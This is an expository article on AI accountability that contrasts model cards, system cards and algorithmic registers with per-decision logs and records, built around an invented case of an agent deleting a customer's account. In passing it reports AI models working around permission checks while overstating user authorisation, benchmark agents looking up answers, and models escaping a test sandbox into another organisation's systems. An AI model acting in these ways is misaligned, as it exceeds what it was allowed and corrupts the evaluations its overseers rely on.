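# System documentation and decision records in AI accountability

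## The two kinds of record and the questions they answer

AI accountability concerns who must answer for what an AI system does, to whom, and with what evidence. That evidence comes in two broad kinds. System-level documentation describes an AI system or model in general, including its purpose, training, tests, limits and safeguards. Decision-level evidence records what a system received, did and produced in one case. Developers and public bodies publish system-level documentation, mostly in formats that researchers, companies and cities introduced between 2018 and 2022. Decision-level evidence usually stays with the companies that build or run the system, and outsiders tend to ask for it only after something has gone wrong.

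### A deleted account

An invented example can introduce the vocabulary. A chain of opticians keeps an account for every customer, with eye-test results, prescriptions and purchases. A shop manager asks the chain's AI agent to remove duplicate accounts. The agent finds two accounts with the same surname and address, which belong to a father and his adult daughter. It mistakes them for duplicates and deletes the newer one, which is the daughter's. Some weeks later she comes in for new lenses, and when the shop cannot find her account, she asks why.

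An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or email. The language model at its centre only produces text. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. Anyone assigning blame for an error also has to consider both, because the harness can cause an error that looks like the model's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages.

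A log is a stored sequence of time-stamped events. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines an agent's activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs, which may come from users or tools. A trace is the linked log entries of one run, from the request to the final effect. Engineers often draw it as a tree with the run at the root and every model call and tool call beneath it, as in AAIF's *Agent observability*. The opticians' trace is short enough to show in a table.

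| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Shop manager: remove duplicate customer accounts |
| 09:14:05 | Tool call | Search for accounts that share a surname and address |
| 09:14:06 | Tool result, after the harness cut it to length | Accounts 4417 and 4982: same surname, same address |
| 09:14:11 | Model output | 4982 duplicates 4417; delete 4982 |
| 09:14:12 | Tool call | Delete account 4982 (approval setting: automatic) |
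| 09:14:13 | Tool result | Success: 1 account deleted |

The database returned first names and dates of birth, but the harness dropped them to save space before passing the search result to the model.

The last line is a message from the database tool, and it may not match the state of the database. Anthropic separates the two in its definitions. A flight-booking agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, someone has to check the database to learn whether the daughter's account is gone.

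A decision record contains the inputs to one decision, the rule or model applied, the result and who approved it. For the deletion, it would include the rule for counting two accounts as duplicates, which the trace above lacks. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that this gap is common. Organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to which material and with what limits. Later readers then take the label for more than it meant. At the opticians, "duplicate" meant only that two accounts shared a surname and an address, but the agent acted as if it meant that they belonged to one person.

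### The five case questions

The daughter's "why" contains several questions, and a dispute over almost any AI output turns on the same five.

1. What did the system do?
2. What information did it have?
3. Which version, instructions and settings were in force?
4. Which step introduced the error?
5. Who authorised or reviewed the action?

The opticians can answer the first two questions immediately from the trace. The agent deleted account 4982, and when it did so, it had two account numbers, a surname and an address.

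On the third question, the trace records only the approval setting. It omits the model's version and the standing instructions that the firm or its supplier gave the agent. Even a model name might not identify the model that ran. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes how AI providers offer names that always point to the latest release, so the same name can lead to a different model a month later. Some services also send a request to another model when the first is down or overloaded. An engineer who reruns the opticians' request in a later month may therefore be testing a different model.

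Failure attribution means finding the step and the component that introduced an error. Here the trace narrows the candidates to three: the search, which matched on too little; the harness, which dropped the first names; and the model, which drew a conclusion its information did not support. Choosing between them requires the full search result and some knowledge of how the harness is supposed to handle long results, which is a fact about the system rather than about that morning's events.

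The manager asked for duplicates to be deleted, but nobody approved this particular deletion. Someone had earlier set approvals to automatic. The trace does not show who did this, and that person may work for the opticians or the supplier.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European government, but the definition fits AI accountability fairly well. The actor can be a person or an organisation, so in the invented case it is the opticians, perhaps together with their supplier, and not the agent. The forum can be a court, an ombudsman, an audit office or a superior. The daughter can ask questions herself, but she will probably need a court or a data protection authority for a judgement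 that has consequences for the firm.

Under this definition, accountability is retrospective, because the actor explains past conduct. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, since openness alone does not bring a specific forum to examine what was done. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite because it can give a forum the information it needs. Whether a given document provides that information depends on its intended purpose.

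### Model cards, system cards and registers

A model card is a structured document of one or two pages that describes a single trained model's intended use, test results and limits. The developer writes it and releases it with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after researchers, including their co-author Timnit Gebru, had found that commercial computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Those errors were discovered only once the systems were in use. The card has nine sections, which cover model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

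The core of a model card is its results, which developers should break down by group and by combinations of groups. A sample card for a smile detector shows a higher false discovery rate for older men than for anyone else, meaning that when the detector classed an older man as smiling, it was more often wrong. A buyer can act on that information before using the detector.

Mitchell and colleagues list seven groups of readers. Most of these groups, such as developers, purchasing organisations and policymakers, have a choice to make about a model. The last group is people affected by a model, who might "use information in the card to pursue remedies", though the paper does not explain how. The most likely use is in a discrimination complaint, where a published error rate for the complainant's own group would be relevant. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's value depends on its creator's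 integrity, and they recommend outside audits as well.

A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with a model or product, covering its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The term originally had a more modest meaning. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and their colleagues at Meta observed that ranking a social media feed takes several models, ordinary software and sometimes human reviewers. Separate model cards leave out how data pass between these parts. The Meta system card therefore had a diagram of the whole system, links to the model cards, and a walkthrough of one example input, which the reader might alter to see how the response changed. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with the underlying argument that risk arises along the whole path from data through model to product.

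Meta released a prototype system card for Instagram's feed ranking in February 2022 and hoped that both experts and laypeople would understand it. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) acknowledges that the systems change constantly and that one card may not apply equally to every reader, because the company keeps testing new features on its users.

Developers of large language models now use the name "system card" for the report they publish at a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers pre-release tests in seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and the safety of agents. It also contains some findings from monitored use inside the company, including one relevant to a firm choosing a model for its customer database. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored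 outputs, Mythos 5.1 took actions such as working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

An algorithmic register is a public list of the algorithms that public bodies use, with an entry describing each one. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first ones in 2020 with the company Saidot, according to Amsterdam Smart City. At the launch, VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries* described entries that listed the training datasets, how the algorithm was used and what staff did with its predictions. A national Dutch register followed in December 2022. The public body writes each entry for citizens, organisations and journalists, and is supposed to keep it current while the algorithm is in use. The Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* lists seven goals, including trust in government, explainability and a stronger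 position for citizens and companies. According to that page, publication is still voluntary but will become a legal duty. The opticians' agent would not appear in such a register because the opticians are a private firm.

### What each record could answer

The next table shows which case questions a reader could answer from each record if its writers did their work well. For the register, we assume that a city runs the agent.

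| Case question | Model card | System card | Register entry | Trace | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | No | No | No | Yes | The result only |
| What information did it have? | No | Usual kinds of data | Usual kinds of data | Yes | Yes |
| Which version, instructions and settings were in force? | Describes a version, not which one ran | Describes a version, not which one ran | The current version, if up to date | If the harness logs them | If the writer includes them |
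| Which step introduced the error? | No | No | No | Yes, if it covers every step | Rarely |
| Who authorised or reviewed the action? | No | No | The usual role of staff | Approvals during the run | Yes |

Mitchell and colleagues gave the model card a version field partly so that readers could tie known bugs to the right version of a model. That is useful in a dispute once somebody has established which version ran. To record this, Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt", a compact record of the model version, fallbacks and tools behind one answer. Schmalbach intends it to supplement the model card.

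Other papers draw the same distinction. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, classes model cards as static documentation that does not capture decisions in individual interactions. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) extends the point to management standards, arguing that an organisation can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and still be unable to say what the claims in a given output rested on. Brandes also says that a model card does not record any particular decision. Each of these papers uses the point to argue for its own record or mechanism, so their agreement is weak evidence, and court files and accident investigations are a better test.

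System documentation and decision records serve different purposes, so a model card is not defective if it cannot answer a question it was not written to answer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration treats the two as having separate benefits in *AI System Documentation* (2024). It says that documentation of design and testing helps people decide where a system is fit for use and see whose interests its developers considered, while a record of inputs and outputs can form part of a chain of evidence.

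The general documents can still matter in a dispute. Suppose the supplier's documentation had warned against letting the agent delete records without human approval. The warning would not show what happened at 09:14, but a court would weigh it heavily when deciding whether the opticians were at fault. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) cites Mozilla's comment that regulators can use model cards as a starting point for an investigation. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long model cards and system cards are important but do not serve the needs of affected people.

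Investigators of agent incidents will often want both kinds of record, and Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Some causes never appear in a log. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. The company said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. A log of any one conversation from that week would show the flattery but not the training changes.

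## Theory: why a description of a system cannot settle a single case

A log of one conversation can omit a cause that lies in training, as a log from the flattering version of GPT-4o would have. Conversely, a general description of a system cannot establish what happened in a single case.

1. A description of a system covers all of its runs.
2. Many different histories of one run fit the same description.
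3. A dispute is about which of those histories occurred.
4. So the description alone cannot decide the dispute.

Suppose the supplier's documentation of the opticians' system is accurate: the agent searches for matching accounts, the harness shortens long results, and the model chooses which accounts to delete. In one history that fits this description, the harness dropped the first names, so the model never saw them. In another, the search result was short enough that the harness left it intact, and the model read both first names and deleted the daughter's account anyway. The two histories call for different repairs and perhaps different defendants, but the documentation cannot show which one occurred.

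The disputed claim here is that the model never saw the first names. The description settles the dispute if that claim is true in every possible history of the run that fits the description, or false in every one. Otherwise, someone has to find out which of those histories occurred. Better documentation rules out more histories, but seldom enough to settle the dispute, because its author writes before the run and does not know what the user will ask or what the database will return.

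A system's description may also be inconsistent with what happened in a particular case. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that day-to-day practice tends to differ from specifications and prescribed workflows. A reviewer who relies on those documents may therefore reconstruct a sequence of events that did not happen.

### General and specific causation

Courts make a similar distinction in cases about harmful substances. General causation is whether a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation is whether it did so in a particular person. Epidemiology addresses the general question, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, because it measures how much more often a disease occurs in groups exposed to the substance. According to Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug Device Developments of 2025* (2025),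 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reaffirmed in Ruffin v. BP and Williams v. BP that people who sue over toxic exposure must prove each kind of causation independently.

System-level documentation can supply the general half. If a system card reports a test in which an agent deleted the wrong records, it shows that the agent can make this mistake, but not that the agent, rather than a shop assistant, deleted the daughter's account. Wagner (2024) notes that tort liability requires proof of causation, and that causation matters even more under strict liability, where the claimant need not prove fault. If a law made the opticians strictly liable for their agent, the daughter would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, unless the law also presumed causation.

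The parallel with disease is imperfect, and the difference ought to help people harmed by software. A disease often leaves no trace of which exposure caused it, but a computer system can record its inputs and steps as it runs. So when specific evidence is missing, it is often because somebody chose not to log or keep it.

### Statistical and individualised evidence

In a civil court, the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so one could argue that a published error rate, which is a probability, is sometimes enough. Philosophers and lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether a bare statistic can meet that standard.

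In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about any one spectator. The probability that a given spectator did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should apparently win a suit against any of them. In a later version, Cohen had the organisers choose the defendant at random from the people in the seats. But if they can win against one spectator on this evidence, they can win against all 1,000 and collect 1,000 entrance fees, even though 499 people have paid.

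Cohen thought this absurd and blamed the assumption that legal proof follows the ordinary mathematics of probability, under which the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. The spectator therefore loses despite a 0.499 chance of having paid. Cohen wanted courts to compare the strength of the two sides' cases instead. On that view, a headcount is hardly any case against a particular spectator.

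In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes a case in which a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She cannot see its colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten taxis in town that evening, so the probability that the taxi belonged to Red Cab is 0.6. Most people would still hesitate to make Red Cab pay. Thomson suggests that they hesitate because Red Cab's share of the taxis has no causal connection to the alleged fact that one of its taxis caused the accident. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would supply a connection, because the taxi's being red would explain the witness's belief. News of a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also supply one, because the party would explain the accident.

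Individualised evidence of this kind need not make the conclusion more probable, and Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic. She uses a lottery to explain why such evidence still matters. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets and concludes, with a probability of 0.95, that Bert will lose. Bert does lose, but Alfred did not know that he would. Alfred was lucky to be right, and would have been lucky even if there had been a million tickets. Similarly, if a jury finds against Red Cab on a 0.6 probability and Red Cab did cause the accident, the verdict is true by luck. Thomson sympathises with those who consider it unjust to impose liability in that way. Causally connected evidence offers a guarantee, in the sense that the witness would not have seen red unless the taxi was red. In a civil case, the jury need only think it more probable than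 not that it has such a guarantee.

Critics respond that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since our trust in a witness rests on how often such witnesses are right. Thomson grants that they may be right, but answers that a jury can use statistics to judge how far to trust a causal link and still require that there be one.

In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, Schauer (2021) objects to the rodeo example because courts begin with a specified act and ask whether the defendant committed it. The organisers would have to prove that the defendant made one particular fraudulent entry out of the 501, and being among the spectators makes that only 0.001 probable. This resolves the paradox for the rodeo but not for Mrs Smith, whose accident is already identified. Schauer leaves cases like hers open.

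### Ten thousand refusals

An error rate in a system's documentation is the same sort of evidence as the rodeo's headcount. Suppose a public office uses an automated system to decide claims for a rent subsidy. The system refuses 10,000 claims, and according to its documentation 4% of refusals are wrong. About 400 people should therefore have received the subsidy, but none of them could win in court using this figure alone. Each refused claimant has the same 0.04 probability of being one of the 400, and the standard of proof requires a probability above 0.5.

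Error rates broken down by group, as in a model card, would not help them. If the rate for self-employed claimants were 15%, each of them would have a 0.15 probability of having been wrongly refused and would still lose. A much worse system would also produce unfair results. With an error rate of 60%, all 10,000 would win, including 4,000 people with no right to the subsidy, and the office would be in the position of Cohen's spectators. Schauer's correction does not change this, because each refusal is already a specified act with a date and a reference number, and the only uncertainty is whether it was wrong.

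Now suppose the log of one refusal contains a monthly income of 5,200, but the claimant's payslip shows 520 and the income limit for the subsidy is 2,000. Her case no longer depends on the 4%, because the false income would explain the refusal. This makes the log entry individualised evidence in Thomson's sense, and it separates her from thousands of people covered by the same documentation.

Someone who regards all evidence as statistical can reach the same conclusion by counting. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 refusals, 400 are wrong. Incomes ten times too high appear in 200 of the wrong refusals and in ten of the correct ones, where the claimant also failed on another ground. Finding such an entry therefore raises the probability that the claimant had a right to the subsidy from 4% to about 95% (200 of 210). So the case for keeping decision-level evidence holds whether or not such evidence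 differs in kind from statistical evidence, which is the dispute in the rodeo example.

But the claimant needs more than the log. It contains only the number the system received, so she needs her payslip to show that the number was wrong. She also needs the income limit, which is in the general documentation.

### When general evidence is enough

Schauer gives an example in which general evidence does settle the matter. Toll records show that a driver covered 130 miles in 105 minutes on a road with a 65 mph limit. She averaged about 74 mph, so she must have broken the limit somewhere, although nobody can say where. Some disputes about automated decisions have the same structure, in that every sequence of events consistent with the records leads to the same conclusion.

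A decision is easiest to check without a log when a fixed public rule governs it. If the office grants the subsidy to everyone with an income of up to 2,000, the claimant can prove that her refusal was wrong by applying the rule to her payslip. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) makes the general point that anyone who has the rules and the inputs can reconstruct a decision that followed fixed rules. Occasionally the rule itself is unlawful, and showing this can settle a dispute without examining the individual decision, as it did with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged incomes.

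For such rules the objection holds, provided both sides agree on the inputs and the question is whether the outcome was right. Recomputing the result does not show whether a clerk mistyped the income, the software misread a form or the office ran last year's rule. The cause may not matter to a claimant who only wants the subsidy, but it will matter to a supplier whom the office blames for the error.

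The objection weakens as learned models replace fixed rules. Solozobov describes a fraud check in which a model scores a transaction at 0.72. The threshold for human review is 0.75, so the payment goes through, and it later proves fraudulent. Anyone can check the comparison with the threshold, but examining the score requires the model version, the inputs and a record of how the system preprocessed them. Even a perfect reconstruction might not show whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of transaction. Solozobov rated four designs against six groups of evidence fields and judged that fixed-rule systems fill five of the six by construction, while AI agents fill none. These are one author's analytical ratings, but the ordering makes sense because an agent chooses many of its steps only while it runs.

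The argument does not apply to claims about patterns either, in this case because they do not concern a single history. A rejected job applicant who alleges racial discrimination has to compare many decisions, and the log of one rejection may look ordinary. Thomson even counts hiring statistics as individualised evidence. If the racial composition of a workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the applicant's rejection. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that the scale, decentralisation and complexity of AI tools favour aggregate litigation such as class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together.

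This objection is entirely right about the overall pattern. The 10,000 claimants could use the 4% to show that the office had made about 400 mistakes, and a court might order the office to change the system. Compensating the right people would be harder, because the court would have to identify the 400 or divide the money among all the claimants. Aggregate evidence also tends to depend on individual records, since someone must have examined a sample of refusals one by one to arrive at the 4%.

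Documentation can also narrow the possible causes until one known fact about the case is enough to identify the right one. Suppose the office has published a list of known defects, including one that makes the system ignore the decimal point on scanned forms, so that 520.0 becomes 5,200. A claimant with a copy of her scanned form could then explain the refusal without the log. Usually a list of defects is less conclusive and only helps an investigator decide where to look. At the opticians, a note that the harness shortens long results would make lost first names a plausible cause without proving it. The objection is right that general documents can supply much of the explanation, but completing it requires at least one fact about the individual case. Such a fact is decision-level evidence even if it comes from the claimant's own files.

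### What makes a decision record usable

A log may not be enough to settle a dispute. Cobbe and colleagues propose that organisations aim for reviewability, which means keeping the records someone would need to assess both a single decision and the process behind it. They take the idea from English administrative law, where judges mostly examine how a public body reached its decision, not whether they would have decided differently. A judge may ask, for example, whether the body considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. If the decision was automated, the judge needs to know what information went into the system, but may not need to know how the model works internally.

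Reviewability covers four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The record should therefore include procurement contracts and impact assessments as well as the inputs and outputs of each decision. Cobbe and colleagues want the information to be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will ask for an account. They advise against recording everything, which would take vast storage, endanger privacy and overwhelm the reader. But an incomplete record can also lead readers to look for the problem in the wrong place, as a log of only the model's output would at the opticians.

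The records also have to connect with one another. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) describes traceability as a requirement to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. Technical standards use the word more narrowly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, that a security-relevant action must be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it was taken. For the deleted account, that means a link from the deletion back to the shop manager. The paper argues that such links do not determine whether an action was justified. The manager's request explains why the agent was looking for duplicates, but it does not justify deleting an account that was not a duplicate.

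Brandes specifies what the record of a single decision should contain. The record is sufficient if its account of the decision is true and an outsider can use it and the material it cites, without anything else, to explain the result, judge how far to rely on it, re-derive it and challenge it. If the decision cannot be repeated exactly, the record should state the reason. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The table applies the questions to the opticians, with answers that a good record could have contained.

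| Brandes's question | Answer for account 4982 |
|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The agent: 4982 duplicates 4417 |
| Why was this not already settled? | Relatives can share a surname and an address |
| On what material did the decision rest? | Two account numbers, a surname and an address |
| Who or what decided? | The agent, under an automatic approval setting |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | Same surname and same address count as a duplicate |
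| What resulted, where and for how long? | Deletion from the customer database; backup kept for 90 days |
| What does the result not establish? | That both accounts belonged to one person |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Nobody shows that the accounts had different owners |
| Can anyone re-derive it? | The search, yes; the model may answer differently |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Customer service, with proof of a separate identity |

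Not every event needs such a record. If a published income limit settles a claim mechanically, Brandes considers an ordinary event log enough. When a record is needed, the decision-maker should write it when issuing the decision, because a reader cannot tell a record written afterwards from a rationalisation.

Brandes separates four easily confused properties. Conformance means that a record passes generic mechanical checks, such as whether the required fields exist and the dates agree. Adequacy means that its answers are specific enough for a reader to use. Fidelity means that it is true to the decision as it happened. The merits concern whether the decision was right, and a sufficient record may document a wrong one. The refused claimant's log is faithful, because the system did receive an income of 5,200, and for that reason it exposes a bad decision.

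A record can conform to its format without answering the ten questions. Brandes tested an existing record format of his own, and it accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer those questions were empty. Stricter checks rejected that record but did not detect the boilerplate in the format's five sample records, which gave the same route of challenge for a disputed data label and the admission of a piece of software. Real records seem to have similar weaknesses, judging by the 25 statements from online platforms that Brandes assessed using the ten questions.

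Brandes constructed two records with faults that mechanical checks miss. In the first, he falsified the record of a disputed label so that a dissenting vote appeared as agreement. It passed every check, and a reader would have found it adequate. In the second, a system had applied a rule about changes made after a clinical trial began to a change made before it began. This record also passed, but a reader could discover the mistake by comparing the rule with the dates. Invented records are enough for his purpose, which was only to show that such records can exist. He did not test whether people in a real dispute would do better with a sufficient record than with a conventional one.

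Fidelity is the most difficult property to establish. A procedure that reads only the record cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form, and Brandes cites a proof of the corresponding result for claims about AI agents. An investigator has to inspect the cited items or obtain an independent record, which is one made of the same events by a party or component that the audited system does not control. At the opticians, the database's log of deletions could serve as the independent record, as long as neither the agent nor its harness can write to it.

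## Document studies: what model cards, system cards and registers contain

Even a complete and accurate description of a system is consistent with many different sequences of events in a single run, and the documents developers publish are far from complete. Several research teams have counted the omissions. Their scoring sheets show what readers currently expect from such documents, and almost none of the items concern a single output.

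### Model cards

The largest count covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 model repositories on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used keyword searches to look for each of the standard sections in the cards.

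| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can detect a section but can't assess its quality, so the team also sorted the sentences in four of the sections by topic. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections presented results, and these tended to be averages over a whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues had made results for separate groups of people central to the model card. Most cards on Hugging Face therefore lacked the results by group that could have helped someone with a discrimination complaint.

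Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 contained text that model-building software had inserted automatically. This may explain why the section was becoming more common while most others were becoming rarer.

A later and much smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found more complete cards. It rated 100 cards from the same site, and more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model is unsuitable, a warning that can matter in a dispute. The two studies used different samples and categories, so they don't establish a trend.

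### Developers of foundation models

A foundation model, such as the language model inside an agent, is a large model that many different products can use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest their scores.

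Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but part of the fall probably comes from a harder test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to build its model, but in 2025 it did not.

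Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues note that many companies publish a model card or technical report that lacks this information.

The list of indicators is more informative than the scores for someone with a complaint about one output. A few indicators would help with the third case question, about versions, instructions and settings. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six do not disclose how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for customers to be sure they are using the right one. Another indicator covers whether the company discloses its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model. The indicator closest to decision-level evidence covers whether users can see the text a model generates before it gives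 its answer. No indicator covers whether a customer can obtain a record of what the model received and did in a particular run, so a company could score 100 and still be unable to answer the daughter at the opticians.

### Agents and the systems around them

An agent needs documentation of its own, because its tools, memory and permissions affect what it does as much as the model does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, filled in from public information without testing the products.

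Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Another passage of the paper gives the number as two. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation. Agents that automate work inside companies, the type the opticians use, had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%.

An empty field means the researchers found no public information, though a supplier may give its customers more under contract. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct their entries within four weeks, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

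One of their case studies suggests why such agents are hard to document. HubSpot, a supplier of business software, lets customers create agents by filling in templates. The customer decides what triggers the agent and whether its actions need approval. Because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, a full description of the agent would need information from both.

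Official guidance does not yet cover this problem. NIST's draft on AI documentation, NIST AI 300-1, has templates for datasets and models. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the draft as saying that whole systems are "left to future work". At the opticians, the harness cut the search result short and an approval setting allowed the deletion. Both are part of the system around the model, so a supplier could complete the draft's model template perfectly without mentioning either.

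Even a good description of the whole agent would not show whether the agent that ran was the one documented. To check that, Zhao would compare identifiers in the run's records with the documented versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step.

### Five questions for one system card

If the opticians' agent ran on Claude Mythos 5.1, a lawyer for the daughter could search that model's system card for answers to the five case questions.

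The card's only information about what the system did is that under 0.01% of the outputs monitored inside Anthropic involved actions such as working around a broken permission check. At that rate, an agent that produced a million outputs a year would have fewer than 100 such cases. However, the rate comes from Anthropic's own staff and tasks, and may be quite different for an agent working in a shop's customer database. It also can't be used to tell whether the deletion of account 4982 was one of those cases.

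Anthropic wrote the card without knowing of the opticians' database, so the card cannot contain the information that the agent had at 09:14. The card identifies the model it describes, but the opticians' trace omits the model's version, so it doesn't show whether that model handled the request.

The card can only suggest which step introduced the error, and here the suggestion might mislead. Someone who had read about broken permission checks might suspect that the model had exceeded its authority, but the trace points to an automatic approval and a search result without first names. The developer's card would not name whoever authorised the deletion, because the person who set approvals to automatic worked for the opticians or their supplier.

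Algorithmic registers have much the same limits. A resident of Amsterdam or Helsinki could learn from an entry that an official normally checks each result, but not whether anyone checked her own result. Because publication in the Dutch register is still voluntary, a missing entry does not prove that an office decided without an algorithm.

### The scores inside the documents

Much of a system card consists of test scores, and each score summarises many separate runs. A benchmark for agents typically measures the share of its tasks that the agent completes. Whether a particular success or failure should count depends on what happened in that run, so interpreting a system card can require evidence about individual decisions.

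For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared their findings with reports by specialist evaluators. Some scores were too high because web-browsing agents had found the benchmark's own dataset online, or because programming agents had looked up the finished solution in a project's version history. Others were too low. A scoring bug in one benchmark led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict marking in another lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

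The same researchers then examined a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers. One of its measures counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this measure by nearly 50% for the leading agents. Logs can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in a pass rate. In earlier benchmark runs that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

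These examples prove that such distortions occur, but not how often, because the researchers were collecting known problems. Since the errors go in both directions, a reader can't correct for them by lowering every score a little.

The documents rarely give readers enough information to check the reported results. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) audited 41 documents, of which 21 came from seven organisations that release models and 20 were evaluation papers. Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, which is how much effort testers allowed for getting the best performance out of the model. The audit also checked whether documents addressed five routes by which answers can reach a model, such as training data that contain the test questions, and none addressed all five.

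The percentages are rough because the two coders often disagreed. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mostly over when an item applied to a document, and less over what the document stated. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap by another method. Of the 13 companies they studied, 12 published results on capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts for repeating the tests, and none disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test data.

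One of the five routes exists only during the test, when an agent looks up the answer online or finds it in files it can access. Benchmark makers cannot rule this out in advance, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to review the transcripts and publish their findings alongside the score.

In their most extreme example, from July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test with their safety settings deliberately relaxed broke out of an isolated environment and into another organisation's systems. OpenAI first disclosed that the break-in had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack had targeted the scoring. Nobody could have settled that disagreement from the benchmark score. According to both accounts, the models also worked out answers by another route during the same runs.

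### Statements of reasons

Documents about single decisions can be uninformative too. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. It also submits a version without personal data to a public database. This database has one entry per decision, rather than one per algorithm as in an algorithmic register, and it listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

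Brandes checked the database's 35-field format against his ten questions for a sufficient decision record. The format allows a full answer to four of the questions, a partial answer to two and no answer to the other four. He then graded 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. The last column of the table shows how many of these statements answered each question in full.

| Question | What the format can answer | Full answers in 25 statements |
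|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | In part | 7 |
| Why was this not already settled? | Not at all | 0 |
| On what material did the decision rest? | In full | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | In full | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | In full | 7 |
| What resulted, where and for how long? | In full | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | In part | 0 |
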